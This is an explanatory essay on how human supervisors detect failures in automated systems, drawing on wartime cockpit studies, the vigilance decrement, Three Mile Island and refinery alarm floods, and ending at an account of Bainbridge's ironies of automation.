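# The human operator as the last line of defence in highly automated systems

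## What the supervisor of an automatic system has to know

In a highly automated system, a machine does most of the work from moment to moment, and a person, called the operator, supervises it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight. So do control-room operators in power stations, drivers of partly automated cars, and users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Designers often count on the operator to catch a failure that every other safeguard has missed, and whether the operator can do so depends heavily on what the system shows about its condition. Psychologists and engineers began to study that dependence in the 1940s, mostly in military cockpits.

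### The basic terms

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Someone baking bread in an electric oven is a supervisor in this sense. The thermostat switches the heating element on and off, while the baker chooses the temperature, checks the bread now and then, and turns the heat down if the crust browns too fast.

A last line of defence is the safeguard that remains after all the others have failed. A home freezer, for example, has a thermostat and perhaps a temperature alarm. If both break, the food will spoil unless somebody notices that it is thawing.

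The operator needs a mental model of the system, meaning some idea of how it works, to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Mental models can be wrong for years without anyone finding out. For example, many people turn a room thermostat up to 30 degrees because they think the room will warm faster. If the boiler is either on or off, it heats at the same rate whatever the setting, and a higher setting only makes it run for longer.

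Situation awareness is wider than a mental model and changes by the second. It means perceiving what is happening now, understanding it and anticipating what follows. For example, a driver on a motorway sees a lorry's indicator flash, realises the lorry is about to pull out, and expects to have to brake.

An annunciator is a light, message or sound, such as the low-fuel light in a car, that signals a particular state or failure to the operator.

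A design-induced error is a mistake that a system's layout, logic or indications make likely, even for a competent operator. Many cookers have four rings in a square and four knobs in a row, and people who have owned one for years still turn on the wrong ring.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or actions instead of checking for oneself. For example, a driver may follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

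Human-systems integration (HSI) means designing people's tasks, displays, staffing and training together with the hardware and software from the start of a project. For example, a supermarket has started too late if it installs six self-service tills and then discovers that one attendant must answer all six flashing lights.

### How a supervisor notices a fault

The operator usually cannot see the state that matters directly, because it is inside a closed tank, a wing or a running program. The operator sees a set of displays instead. To notice and respond to a fault, the operator has to infer the hidden state from the displays, predict what they should show next, compare that prediction with what they do show, and act if the two disagree.

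Suppose a closed tank holds 200 litres and a pump adds 10 litres a minute. The operator infers the current volume from the gauge and, using a mental model of a pump filling a sound tank, predicts that it will reach 250 litres in five minutes. If the gauge then reads only 230, the operator sees a mismatch of 20 litres and looks for a leak or a failing pump. The difference *r* − *p* between the reading *r* and the prediction *p* is a sign that something is wrong only if its size exceeds some tolerance, since gauge readings fluctuate and predictions are rough.

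A different gauge might add 10 litres to its reading for every minute that the pump's switch is on, instead of measuring the liquid with a float. With the same leak of 4 litres a minute, the operator predicts 250 litres after five minutes and the gauge reads 250, but the tank holds 230. After twenty minutes the gauge reads 400 and the tank holds 320. Because *r* and *p* never differ, even a rested, well-trained operator staring at the dial has nothing to notice. Only another source of information would help, such as a second gauge that works differently, or a wet floor.

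A missing indication has the same effect. If a panel has a lamp for low pressure, the operator reasonably treats a dark lamp as evidence that the pressure is fine. But the lamp is also dark when its bulb has burnt out, so an operator who expects no light sees nothing wrong, even if the pressure is low. A silent failure is one that produces no indication the operator would notice.

Automatic control makes some of these cases worse. If a controller holds the tank at 200 litres, the operator expects to see 200 at every glance and can't tell a needle stuck at 200 from a correct reading. Someone filling the tank by hand would notice the stuck needle within a minute or so, because it wouldn't move when they opened the valve. Operating a system by hand continually tests its instruments without extra work, and a supervisor who only watches loses that test.

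The operator's prediction can be wrong as well as the reading. An operator with a bad mental model may see trouble where there is none or take a dangerous reading as normal. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) warned that incorrect operators' models could have disastrous results, and said that researchers had no well-developed method for finding out which model an operator was using. It also found no good principles for designing the supervisor's job, partly because mental workload had proved hard to measure. Even when the prediction is correct and the gauge accurate, an operator who trusts the machine too readily can see the mismatch and explain it away.

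### Look-alike controls

These questions first arose with systems that were not very automatic. During the Second World War, the phrase "pilot error" appeared more and more often in accident reports. One puzzle was that crews of the American P-47, B-17 and B-25 kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps (hinged wing panels that help an aircraft fly slowly), dropping the aircraft onto its belly.

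In 1943 the Army asked Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, to find out why pilots of three types of aircraft were confusing the wheel and flap controls. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) reports that the two controls sat side by side in these aircraft, and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. This comparison makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, since the careless pilots would all have had to end up in the same three types of aircraft.

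Mechanics applied a cheap remedy. They attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake, and manufacturers worldwide adopted the shapes after the war. Roscoe, an engineering psychologist who entered the field soon after the war, wrote largely from memory and gives no counts. Other retellings differ slightly. The Association for Psychological Science describes B-17s crashing on landing, but also attributes the accidents to the identical switches.

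Laboratory work soon gave shape coding somewhat firmer support, but also showed a limit to it. Fitts's *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947), a collection of wartime and early post-war studies, includes experiments by Joseph Weitz on a mock-up with four control handles. Pairs of red and green lights came on in different arrangements, and people had to pull the handle that matched each arrangement. A wrong pull put the lights out for two seconds. People practised for four one-minute trials, rested, and did four more, in some cases after Weitz had rearranged the handles.

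Weitz compared each group with one whose handles had stayed the same. When a handle moved but kept its shape, performance fell only a little. The critical ratio, which is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, was 1.50, well within what chance could produce. When both place and shape changed, the ratio was 3.18, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Groups whose handles changed shape but not position did about as well as people whose handles had not changed. So people seem to rely on position first. A distinctive shape is most useful where designers cannot keep the controls in the same place from one aircraft to the next, as was usual in the 1940s.

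### What pilots reported

Paul Fitts arrived at Wright Field in 1945 to lead a new psychology branch, and he and Captain Richard Jones began to collect pilots' accounts of their own mistakes. In 1947 they produced two reports, one of which analysed 460 errors in using controls. They had gathered these through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022).

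The results also reached the public. *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a post-war newspaper story, credits only "an air force study", but its categories match those of Fitts and Jones. Half of the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot worked the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, in which the pilot moved a control too far, not far enough or too slowly. In nearly another fifth, the pilot forgot to do something. In the rest, the pilot moved a control in the wrong direction, moved it by accident or could not reach it. Confusing the flap and wheel controls accounted for one error in eight. The newspaper noted that these two controls sometimes still had the same shape, so the shaped knobs had evidently not yet reached every cockpit.

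The companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), dealt with reading instruments and interpreting signals, and bears more closely on supervision. It drew on interviews with fifty pilots individually and fifty more in groups, along with 524 printed forms. All reports were anonymous, and Fitts and Jones accepted only detailed accounts from the pilot who had made the error or from an eyewitness. They sorted 270 errors into nine kinds.

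| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or with a pointer and a numbered window | 18% | Reading the altimeter wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Reversing the meaning of an indication | 17% | Steepening a bank while trying to level the wings |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Taking the pilot's reach for a trim control as the sign to raise the wheels |
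| Failing to read a marking clearly | 14% | Missing a setting because the marks are dirty |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | 13% | Taking the engine-speed dial for the manifold pressure gauge |
| Trusting an instrument that is not working | 9% | Steering by a compass that has lost its power |
| Misreading the scale | 6% | Taking "8" on the gyro compass for 8 degrees instead of 80 |
| Believing bodily sensations over instruments | 5% | Feeling a steep spiral in cloud during a straight climb |
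| Forgetting to look | 4% | Taking off without checking the fuel gauge |

The altimeter caused the most trouble. Its three pointers shared one small dial and covered about 40,000 feet in steps of 20, or some 2,000 intervals. Thirty-six pilots described an error of exactly 1,000 feet, and in most of the altimeter cases the pilot thought the aircraft was higher than it was. One B-29 pilot who made this mistake while practising landings at night hit the ground short of the runway, bounced, and then landed safely. In 125 of the 270 cases the person who erred was flying as first pilot, so these were not mainly beginners' mistakes.

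The 9 per cent who trusted an instrument that was not working account for twenty-five cases of false indication, like the one from the tank. In one account, the radio operator of a C-47 switched off an electrical inverter because it was interfering with reception. The pilot did not know, kept steering by a compass that needed the inverter, and was well off course before finding out. In another, a P-47 took off with its engine-speed dial showing 500 revolutions a minute. The pilot believed the dial, forced the engine into its emergency setting, and flew a circuit with the engine turning at over 3,000.

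Fitts and Jones pointed out that a pilot can discover a failed instrument only by checking it against others, unless it has a device that shows when it has failed. If two instruments disagree, the pilot often cannot be sure which is right. Most artificial horizons of the time had a flag to show that the crew had locked the gyroscope, but nothing to show that it had toppled and its readings were meaningless. Fitts and Jones recommended warning flags on instruments wherever feasible, and for gyroscopes a flag for toppling as well as for locking.

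Such a collection shows that experienced people made these errors. It does not show how often, since nobody knows how many times pilots read the same dials correctly, and it depends on what people remembered and chose to tell. Only 187 of the 524 forms described an instrument error, a smaller yield than from the question about controls. Fitts and Jones suggested that pilots either made fewer errors with instruments or often failed to notice them. The mismatch account makes the second explanation quite likely, because moving the wrong lever soon has consequences, while a misread dial may have none that the pilot can trace.

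The categories may not all apply equally well to other systems either. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the questions to compare flying with driving and with using computers. The control errors of drivers and computer users were very similar, but the scheme for instrument errors applied less well. Finding out how people misread a new kind of display probably requires studying that display.

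### The clock test

A supervisor can also miss an indication that is clearly displayed. The Royal Air Force had begun to suspect this of its radar operators, who spent hours waiting for faint and rare signals, and asked the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In work published in 1948, Mackworth greatly simplified the radar operator's task. For two hours, a person watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps, one each second, and had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump. The double jumps came at irregular intervals, about a dozen times each half hour.

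In Mackworth's experiments, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour on watch, then declined more gradually until the end. When he telephoned mid-watch and asked the observer to try harder, detection recovered for a time, so tired eyes can hardly have been the only cause. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks where targets are rare and the watch is long.

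The 10 per cent figure does not carry over to a cockpit or a control room, because Mackworth's watchers had one dull thing to look at and no reason to understand it, while most operators have several jobs and some idea of what ought to happen next. The direction of the result is more likely to hold, because a reliable automatic system gives its operator very few failures to find, and people tend to miss rare signals when they watch for long periods. Roscoe concluded that people are such poor watchkeepers that machines should monitor them instead of the other way round, a view that many found disturbing at first.

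### After "human error"

Before this work, an inquiry could reasonably conclude that the cause was a pilot pulling the wrong lever, and that the remedy was to choose better pilots or train them harder. Psychologists had mostly accepted this. Fitts (1949) observed in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* that they had usually treated the engineer's machine as finished and tried only to fit people to it. Chapanis, and then Fitts and Jones, gave investigators reason to ask also what about the machine had made the error likely. Fitts and Jones put "pilot error" in quotation marks and concluded that proper design should be able to eliminate most instrument-reading errors, although only after a great deal more research. They began by assuming that design was to blame, and their 270 anecdotes could not establish it. The comparison with the C-47 and the success of the shaped knobs are better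 evidence.

Fitts also gave a numerical argument, building on work by Chapanis, for spending effort on the human side. If the errors of a machine and its operator are unrelated, their squares add:

total² = machine² + human²

With a typical machine error of 10 units and a human error of 50, the total is about 51. A perfect machine would reduce it to 50, an improvement of 2 per cent, while a perfect operator would reduce it to 10. The calculation does not show how to improve the operator's performance, and it could equally be used to argue for removing the operator. It is also valid only if the two errors are unrelated, and in the cockpit they often were related because the layout was causing the pilot's mistakes. Fitts gave a longer formula for related errors that includes their correlation.

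The habit of blaming operators weakened slowly. The newspaper that reported the control errors still blamed pilots in its headline, and it quoted a senior accident investigator who wanted standard cockpits and more training. By July 1967 the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board had published a study of design-induced pilot errors, prompted by the many fatal accidents that investigators had blamed on pilots. Dawes (2012), in a briefing for the Aerospace Corporation, still called human error the primary cause of 60 to 90 per cent of major accidents and incidents in complex systems, but added that many of the errors result from poor design. If so, the percentage is a poor measure of how careful operators are.

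Human-systems integration grew out of the same reasoning. Armed forces found that they could not decide on displays, crew numbers and training separately, because a display that is hard to read requires longer training and a smaller crew needs clearer displays. The US Navy introduced a method for weighing manpower against hardware in 1977. The Army followed in 1986 with MANPRINT, a programme that covered equipment design, staffing, selection, training, safety and health together. The Pentagon first treated human-systems integration as a separate subject in its general rules for buying equipment in 2003.

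Fitts and Jones asked how to make an instrument readable for someone flying the aircraft. A wartime pilot who misread a dial could often feel the aircraft respond, and so had a second chance to notice the error. Over the following decades, automation took over more of the manual control. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that it tended to leave the operator with the hardest part of the job. The question then became what a system must show a person who no longer operates it by hand.

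## Three Mile Island and control-room alarms, 1977–1999

Operators in a nuclear control room cannot see the reactor or feel it respond, so they know its condition almost entirely from their panels. In March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a trained crew read its panels and concluded that the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through a stuck valve.

### The pressurizer, the relief valve and emergency cooling

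In a pressurized water reactor, pumps push water around a closed loop, past the hot fuel and then through steam generators, where it heats a separate water circuit whose steam drives the turbine. The water in the closed loop is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure falls far enough, the water boils, and steam carries heat away from the fuel much less well than liquid water does.

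The pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the loop, keeps the pressure steady. It holds water in the lower part and steam above. When the water in the loop warms and expands, some of it rises into the tank and compresses the steam. If the pressure still climbs too high, a relief valve at the top opens to let steam into a drain tank, then closes when the pressure has dropped. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can shut the block valve in the same line. If the loop loses water, emergency pumps force in more, a process called high-pressure injection.

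The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, assuming that if the pressurizer held water, the rest of the loop must be full. That works as long as the only steam in the system is the cushion at the top of the pressurizer. Their training had also taught them to fear a completely full pressurizer, because without the steam cushion a little extra water or heat makes the pressure jump, which can damage the pipes.

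### The morning of 28 March 1979

Most of the times given here come from the preliminary chronology in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to plant owners eight days after the accident. Several other details come from the presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny.

At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped and the turbine shut down. With nothing to take its heat away, the water in the loop expanded. The relief valve opened within 3 to 6 seconds, at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), and the reactor shut itself down a few seconds later. A shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat for days. By about 15 seconds the pressure had dropped to 2,205 psi and the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The valve's lamp on the panel went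 out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut.

At the same time, a second fault kept water from reaching the steam generators. Three auxiliary pumps had started, and by 30 seconds all three were running at pressure, but somebody had left valves closed in both lines. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. According to the Kemeny Commission, two lamps on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hung over one lamp, and nobody could explain why the crew had missed the other.

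The level in the pressurizer began to rise after one minute. At two minutes the pressure had fallen to 1,600 psi and emergency cooling started automatically, as designed. The level kept rising and went off the top of the scale. An operator stopped one emergency pump at about four and a half minutes. At six minutes the pressure in the loop reached 1,350 psi, and the water, at 584°F (307°C), was at its boiling point for that pressure and began to boil. The crew stopped a second pump at about ten and a half minutes.

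A pump came on at seven and a half minutes to clear water from the floor of the reactor building. At fifteen minutes the drain tank, which had filled with discharge from the relief valve, burst its safety disc. The plant then seemed to settle. For about forty minutes the pressure stayed near 1,015 psi and the temperature near 550°F, the boiling point at that pressure. The main coolant pumps were now moving a mixture of water and steam, which made them vibrate badly. The operators stopped the pumps on one side of the loop at an hour and a quarter to prevent damage, and those on the other side 25 minutes later. Pockets of steam kept the water from circulating without the pumps, and the fuel soon began to overheat.

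About two hours and twenty minutes into the accident, the crew closed the block valve and ended the leak. By then the top of the fuel had been out of the water for some time. Steady cooling did not return until sixteen hours after the start. Engineers who examined the reactor years later found that about half of the fuel had melted.

### Why a high level looked like too much water

The water level in the pressurizer rose even though the loop was losing water. A leak near the bottom of the tank would have lowered the level, but the stuck valve was at the very top. The pressure was lowest there, so the contents of the loop moved towards it. As the loop boiled, steam bubbles took up far more room than the water they came from and pushed the remaining water up into the tank. When somebody opens a shaken bottle of fizzy drink, the liquid similarly climbs the neck while the bottle loses its contents.

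The gauge was broadly right about the pressurizer, but the operators were wrong about what its reading meant for the rest of the system. Unlike in the false-gauge example described earlier, a reading on another dial did not match the prediction. Too much water in the loop should have meant high pressure, but the pressure was low. The two readings conflicted, and the crew's training had taught them which one to act on.

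Several other indications could have put them right:

- The pressure and temperature together showed that the water was boiling. Fifteen seconds into the accident the pressure was about 450 psi above the boiling threshold for that temperature. At six minutes the margin was zero. No instrument displayed the margin, so an operator would have had to take two readings and look up the answer in a table.
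- The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot. The Kemeny Commission found that it reached 285°F, and a plant procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the pipe was usually warm. The crew put the reading down to the leak and to the steam that had passed through when the valve first opened.
- Pressure and temperature in the drain tank were rising, but the gauges were on a panel behind the main one, out of sight of the operators at the controls.

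Later evidence was stranger and therefore easier to disbelieve. The temperature gauge for the water leaving the reactor went off its scale at 620°F. The computer had sensors above the fuel, but its programmers had set it to print question marks for anything over 700°F. Ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged fuel caught fire, and the pressure in the reactor building briefly jumped to 28 psi. Some people in the control room attributed the jump to an instrument fault.

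The NRC told owners of similar reactors to instruct their operators not to rely on the pressurizer level alone. It also ruled that operators could stop the high-pressure emergency cooling pumps only if the low-pressure pumps had taken over and run steadily for 20 minutes, or if the high-pressure pumps had run for at least 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 degrees below its boiling point. If that margin disappeared, the operators had to turn the high-pressure pumps on again. The rule is a good one because it depends on this margin, which protects the fuel. It also took a decision away from the operators, and the NRC asked for procedures that would keep them from overriding automatic safety systems in general. This was fair on the evidence of the first ten minutes, when the emergency pumps started correctly and people stopped them. But the leak ended only when a person worked out where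 the water was going, because nothing in the plant would close the block valve automatically.

### Command, position and effect

The lamp for the relief valve was lit when electric current was holding the valve open, and dark when the current was off. It therefore showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The current went off at the right moment, so the lamp was working correctly when it misled the crew. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), a short incident summary for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute.

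A display can show three different things about a part such as a valve: the command sent to it, its actual position, and its effect on the rest of the system. Similarly, an e-mail program marks a message "sent" when the command has gone out and "delivered" when the message has arrived, but only a reply shows that it had any effect.

| Display | Where its information comes from | What the crew would have learned |
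|---|---|---|
| Command | The electrical signal to the valve | The valve has had the order to close |
| Position | A switch or rod touching the moving part | The valve is still open |
| Effect | Flow, temperature or pressure beyond the valve | Steam is still leaving the loop |

If the panel had shown the valve's position as well as the command sent to it, the crew would have seen within seconds that the two differed. A simple circuit can compare them automatically, allowing the valve a few seconds to move and then lighting an annunciator if they still differ.

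Displaying position is not always enough either. In the same accident, the panel correctly showed that the auxiliary pumps were running, but they were delivering no water. Only a display of flow into the steam generators would have shown this directly. But indications of effect usually have more than one possible cause, and the crew had a harmless explanation for the hot pipe. For a part this important, it is probably worth displaying the command, the position and the effect.

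There is a little evidence on how much a position indicator helps. A relief valve also stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, and operators found the fault in about three minutes. A reader commenting on nuclear writer Jack Devanney's newsletter attributes this to a mechanical indicator in the control room that showed the valve's position, citing the NRC's own inquiry into Three Mile Island, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. If the comment is right, the comparison resembles the one between the C-47 and the aircraft with look-alike controls, but it is weaker because it involves a single incident at a plant that another company had designed, and the crews may have differed in other ways.

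Later in 1979 the NRC required a direct indication of relief-valve position and a meter showing the margin to boiling. It then reviewed whole control rooms, and this work eventually led to a guide called NUREG-0711.

### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

The same accident had already begun once at a sister plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, on 24 September 1977. The plant lost the feedwater to its steam generators, its relief valve stuck open, and the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The operators turned off emergency cooling. For about twenty minutes the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, and his crew did almost exactly what the crew at Three Mile Island would do. Then Derivan realised what was happening, the crew shut off the leak and restored the water, and the reactor was not damaged.

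Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat afterwards and the operators had longer to think. The better outcome in Ohio therefore does not by itself show that its crew was better. All five licensed operators involved either turned off the pumps or went along with it. Derivan was also misled by the level at first, and recovered because he eventually realised it was misleading.

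Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, came close to learning from this. Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* discusses two of the company's internal memos. On 1 November 1977 an engineer named Kelly pointed out that the operators had stopped emergency cooling without regard to the pressure in the loop, and suggested some guidelines. He was writing to more senior people and mildly asked for "thoughts" instead of a decision. He also left out what Derivan considers the main point, that the level had gone up because the water was boiling, which nobody had expected.

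A colleague named Walters replied nine days later. He had talked to the training department and thought that the operators had responded correctly given their training. He assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would fall together in any loss of coolant, which the instrument readings at Davis-Besse had just contradicted. He also remarked sarcastically that Kelly's advice would mean a "hydro", a pressure test with the system completely full of water, every time emergency cooling came on.

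In early 1978 another engineer at the company warned that the same event at full power could quite possibly uncover the fuel. The Kemeny Commission found that both the company and the NRC had investigated Davis-Besse, but that neither had told other plants what their operators should do. When Three Mile Island's relief valve stuck in March 1979, its crew had never heard of the earlier case. Derivan recognised the sequence while watching the television news three days later, and could not believe that the crew hadn't known about it.

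### Operators, training and the panel

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor without human error, and that inappropriate action by the operators was the main reason it became serious. It attributed their actions to deficient training, unclear procedures, the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents, and a control room designed without planning for how to manage an accident. The commission directed much of its criticism at the NRC and at the attitudes of the industry, which had come to believe that its plants were safe enough.

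Derivan disputes the order in which blame was assigned. In his account, operators were trained to cut back emergency cooling once the pressurizer level recovered, to avoid filling the pressurizer. This rule was right for most leaks, such as a break in a pipe full of water, but wrong for a leak of steam from the top of the pressurizer. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse had properly understood how a reactor would behave in that case. Babcock & Wilcox nevertheless enforced the rule so strictly that a trainee who broke it would fail the certification exam.

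He compares the operators to drivers who meet real ice after a simulator has taught them to steer the wrong way on it. The drivers have practised the manoeuvre and seen it succeed in the simulator, and they would have failed the test for doing anything else.

The best support for this is that about a dozen operators at two plants, eighteen months apart, made the same choice and thought it was right. A dozen people are unlikely to have all been careless in the same way, and the Walters memo confirms that they were following their training. Derivan was one of the dozen and has an interest in the answer, although he had less need of an excuse than the others because his own reactor survived.

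His explanation of the commission's motives is much weaker. He believes that the investigators saw the real cause and kept quiet about it, partly because of a coming lawsuit between the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox, and partly because they feared what else might be wrong in the other reactors. He offers this as speculation and has no document to support it. The commission did address the subject, finding that Babcock & Wilcox's simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, the combination that misled both crews.

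Each of these causes suggests a different remedy, so it matters in practice which comes first. A valve-position lamp would probably have saved Three Mile Island, since the crew would have closed the block valve early whatever they believed about the water level. It would not have helped with a similar leak from a cracked pipe or another valve at the top of the pressurizer, because the operators would have needed to know that level and pressure can move in opposite directions. A better panel helps with the failures its designers anticipated. Training covers a wider range only if the people who write it understand the machine, which they did not in 1979.

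### Alarm floods

The control room at Three Mile Island also produced too many alarms. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission, and the operators had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones. The computer printed the alarms in the order they arrived, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind, so operators could not use the printout to see what was currently wrong.

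An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive than the operator can read and act on in the time available. It tends to come when the operator most needs the alarms, because one fault in a connected plant disturbs many measurements, each with its own limit and alarm. Computers made the problem worse because an extra alarm in software costs almost nothing. Each alarm on an old panel needed a lamp, wiring and space, so engineers had to choose which ones to install. Airline pilots can face the same problem when several cockpit alerts sound together, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

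An explosion at the Texaco refinery near Pembroke in Wales, on 24 July 1994, made alarm floods a subject in their own right. An electrical storm that morning upset the plant, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep part of it running. Throughout that time, liquid flowed into a vessel but could not leave because the outlet valve was shut. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. As at Three Mile Island fifteen years earlier, the operators were relying on a display that did not show a valve's true position.

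The liquid eventually overfilled the system that carries waste gas to the flare. A pipe broke, and the escaping cloud exploded. Nimmo (2010), in *Situation Critical*, reports from the official inquiry that the control room received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. An operator who spent only ten seconds on each would have needed more than 45 minutes to get through them all. The one that mattered was for a high level in a drum on the way to the flare.

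The operators also could not sort the alarms by importance, because engineers had given high priority to 87 per cent of those configured in the plant's control system. (Nimmo applies this percentage to the 275 alarms that sounded, but in the inquiry's report it refers to all the configured alarms.) The HSE also found that none of the screens gave an overview of the process. A screen showing the flow into and out of each vessel might have let the operators notice the trouble hours earlier, without any alarm.

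### Targets for alarm rates

The HSE commissioned research on alarm systems after the explosion, and in 1999 EEMUA, a British association of engineering users, published EEMUA 191, a guide to designing them. The guide proposed benchmark alarm rates, all for a single operator.

| Situation | Alarm rate | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
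| | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; the operator will probably abandon the system |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

Pembroke's final rate works out at 250 alarms in ten minutes. Even if two people shared these equally, each would face more than the number at which EEMUA expected operators to give up on the alarms.

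The American standard ISA-18.2 (2009) and the international IEC 62682 (2014) adopted much of this. They treat about six alarms an hour as acceptable and twelve as the most an operator can manage, and define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. They suggest that a plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in floods and that only about 5 per cent of alarms should have high priority, compared with 87 per cent at Pembroke. These figures come largely from industrial experience and judgement, and an operator who knows the plant well may cope with more alarms. They are still useful because managers previously had no agreed way to tell whether a control room had too many.

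To meet the targets, engineers go through the alarms one at a time and ask what the operator should do about each one and how soon. If the operator has nothing to do, it should not be an alarm. Engineers also stop one fault from sounding repeatedly, for example by requiring the reading to fall well below its limit before the alarm can go off again, and they suppress low-flow alarms from pumps that somebody has deliberately switched off.

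### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can be rare, and technically very good, and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 check in 1,000, and that the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 5 per cent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 with a fault and 99,900 without. The alarm sounds for 99 of the faults. It also sounds for 5 per cent of the normal checks, which is 4,995 times. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real:

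share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

False alarms outnumber real ones because normal checks are so much more common than faults. Even if the detector caught every fault, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent instead of 5, about one alarm in six would be real. Designers can also require two detectors to agree. If their errors are unrelated, about 28 per cent of alarms would be real, but the pair would miss two faults in a hundred instead of one. In practice the errors are often related, since the same vibration or power dip can disturb both detectors.

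Operators learn from experience that only 2 per cent of these alarms signal a real fault. Someone who spends five minutes investigating each of fifty alarms will use over four hours and has more than a one in three chance of finding no fault at all. After that, it is natural to silence the alarm first and look later, or to wait for some other sign of trouble. Whether this is also reasonable depends on the stakes. Checking every alarm is worthwhile if missing a real fault would be more than about fifty times as bad as spending the time on a check, and in a refinery it usually would be. During a flood of alarms, though, the operator can check one only by neglecting others, and has to guess which to check.

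The hot pipe at Three Mile Island was a case of this kind. For weeks a high reading had meant a small leak that the crew already knew about, so when an open valve caused a high reading on 28 March, they attributed it to the leak. The calculation also shows that a quiet alarm is strong evidence that nothing is wrong. A fault is present in only one of the 94,906 checks in which the alarm stays quiet. An operator therefore has good reason to trust a quiet alarm, and perhaps to stop looking at the gauges, until the detector itself breaks.

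Operators may ignore alarms even when they are accurate. At Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, alarms often sounded because liquid levels were too high in the absorbers, the tall vessels that strip heavier components out of the gas. According to Nimmo, the Royal Commission on the explosion of 25 September 1998 found that operators had come to regard these alarms as a nuisance, because the plant regularly ran with high levels and nothing happened. The control system did not mark any alarm as more critical than the rest. On the day of the accident, the excess liquid was part of the chain of events that left a heat exchanger dangerously cold and brittle. Managers would have had to stop running the plant in alarm or move the alarm limit to a level that required action, since better detectors would not have helped.

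Nimmo, a control engineer who runs a control-room design company, thinks the industry learned too narrow a lesson from Pembroke. At Pembroke, Longford and BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the safeguard was a level instrument, an alarm and an operator who was expected to respond, and he thinks the designers had not considered how reliable that response would be. EEMUA 191 had been published six years before the Texas City accident. Nimmo wants operators to follow trends on well-designed overview screens and correct a drift before any alarm sounds, with alarms only as a backup. The displays he describes would probably have helped at Pembroke. But his proposal also depends on people watching a process closely for long periods when little goes wrong, and Mackworth's observers had begun to miss signals after half an hour.

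## Automation's ironies and mode confusion in the cockpit, 1980–2002

Nimmo's control room depends on operators who can watch a steady process for hours and then correct it skilfully. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already questioned whether anyone can do this job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants but took some examples from aircraft, where computers were taking over much of the flying. Over the next two decades pilots often misunderstood what those computers were doing, and researchers began to work out why.

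### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will try to automate their work, but can automate only the tasks that he or she knows how to specify. The operator gets the rest, such as dealing with a combination of faults that nobody foresaw. These tasks were not chosen to suit people, and the designer may have given little thought to making them easier. The operator also has to cope with the designer's mistakes. Bainbridge had no figures for such mistakes, and remarked that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them.

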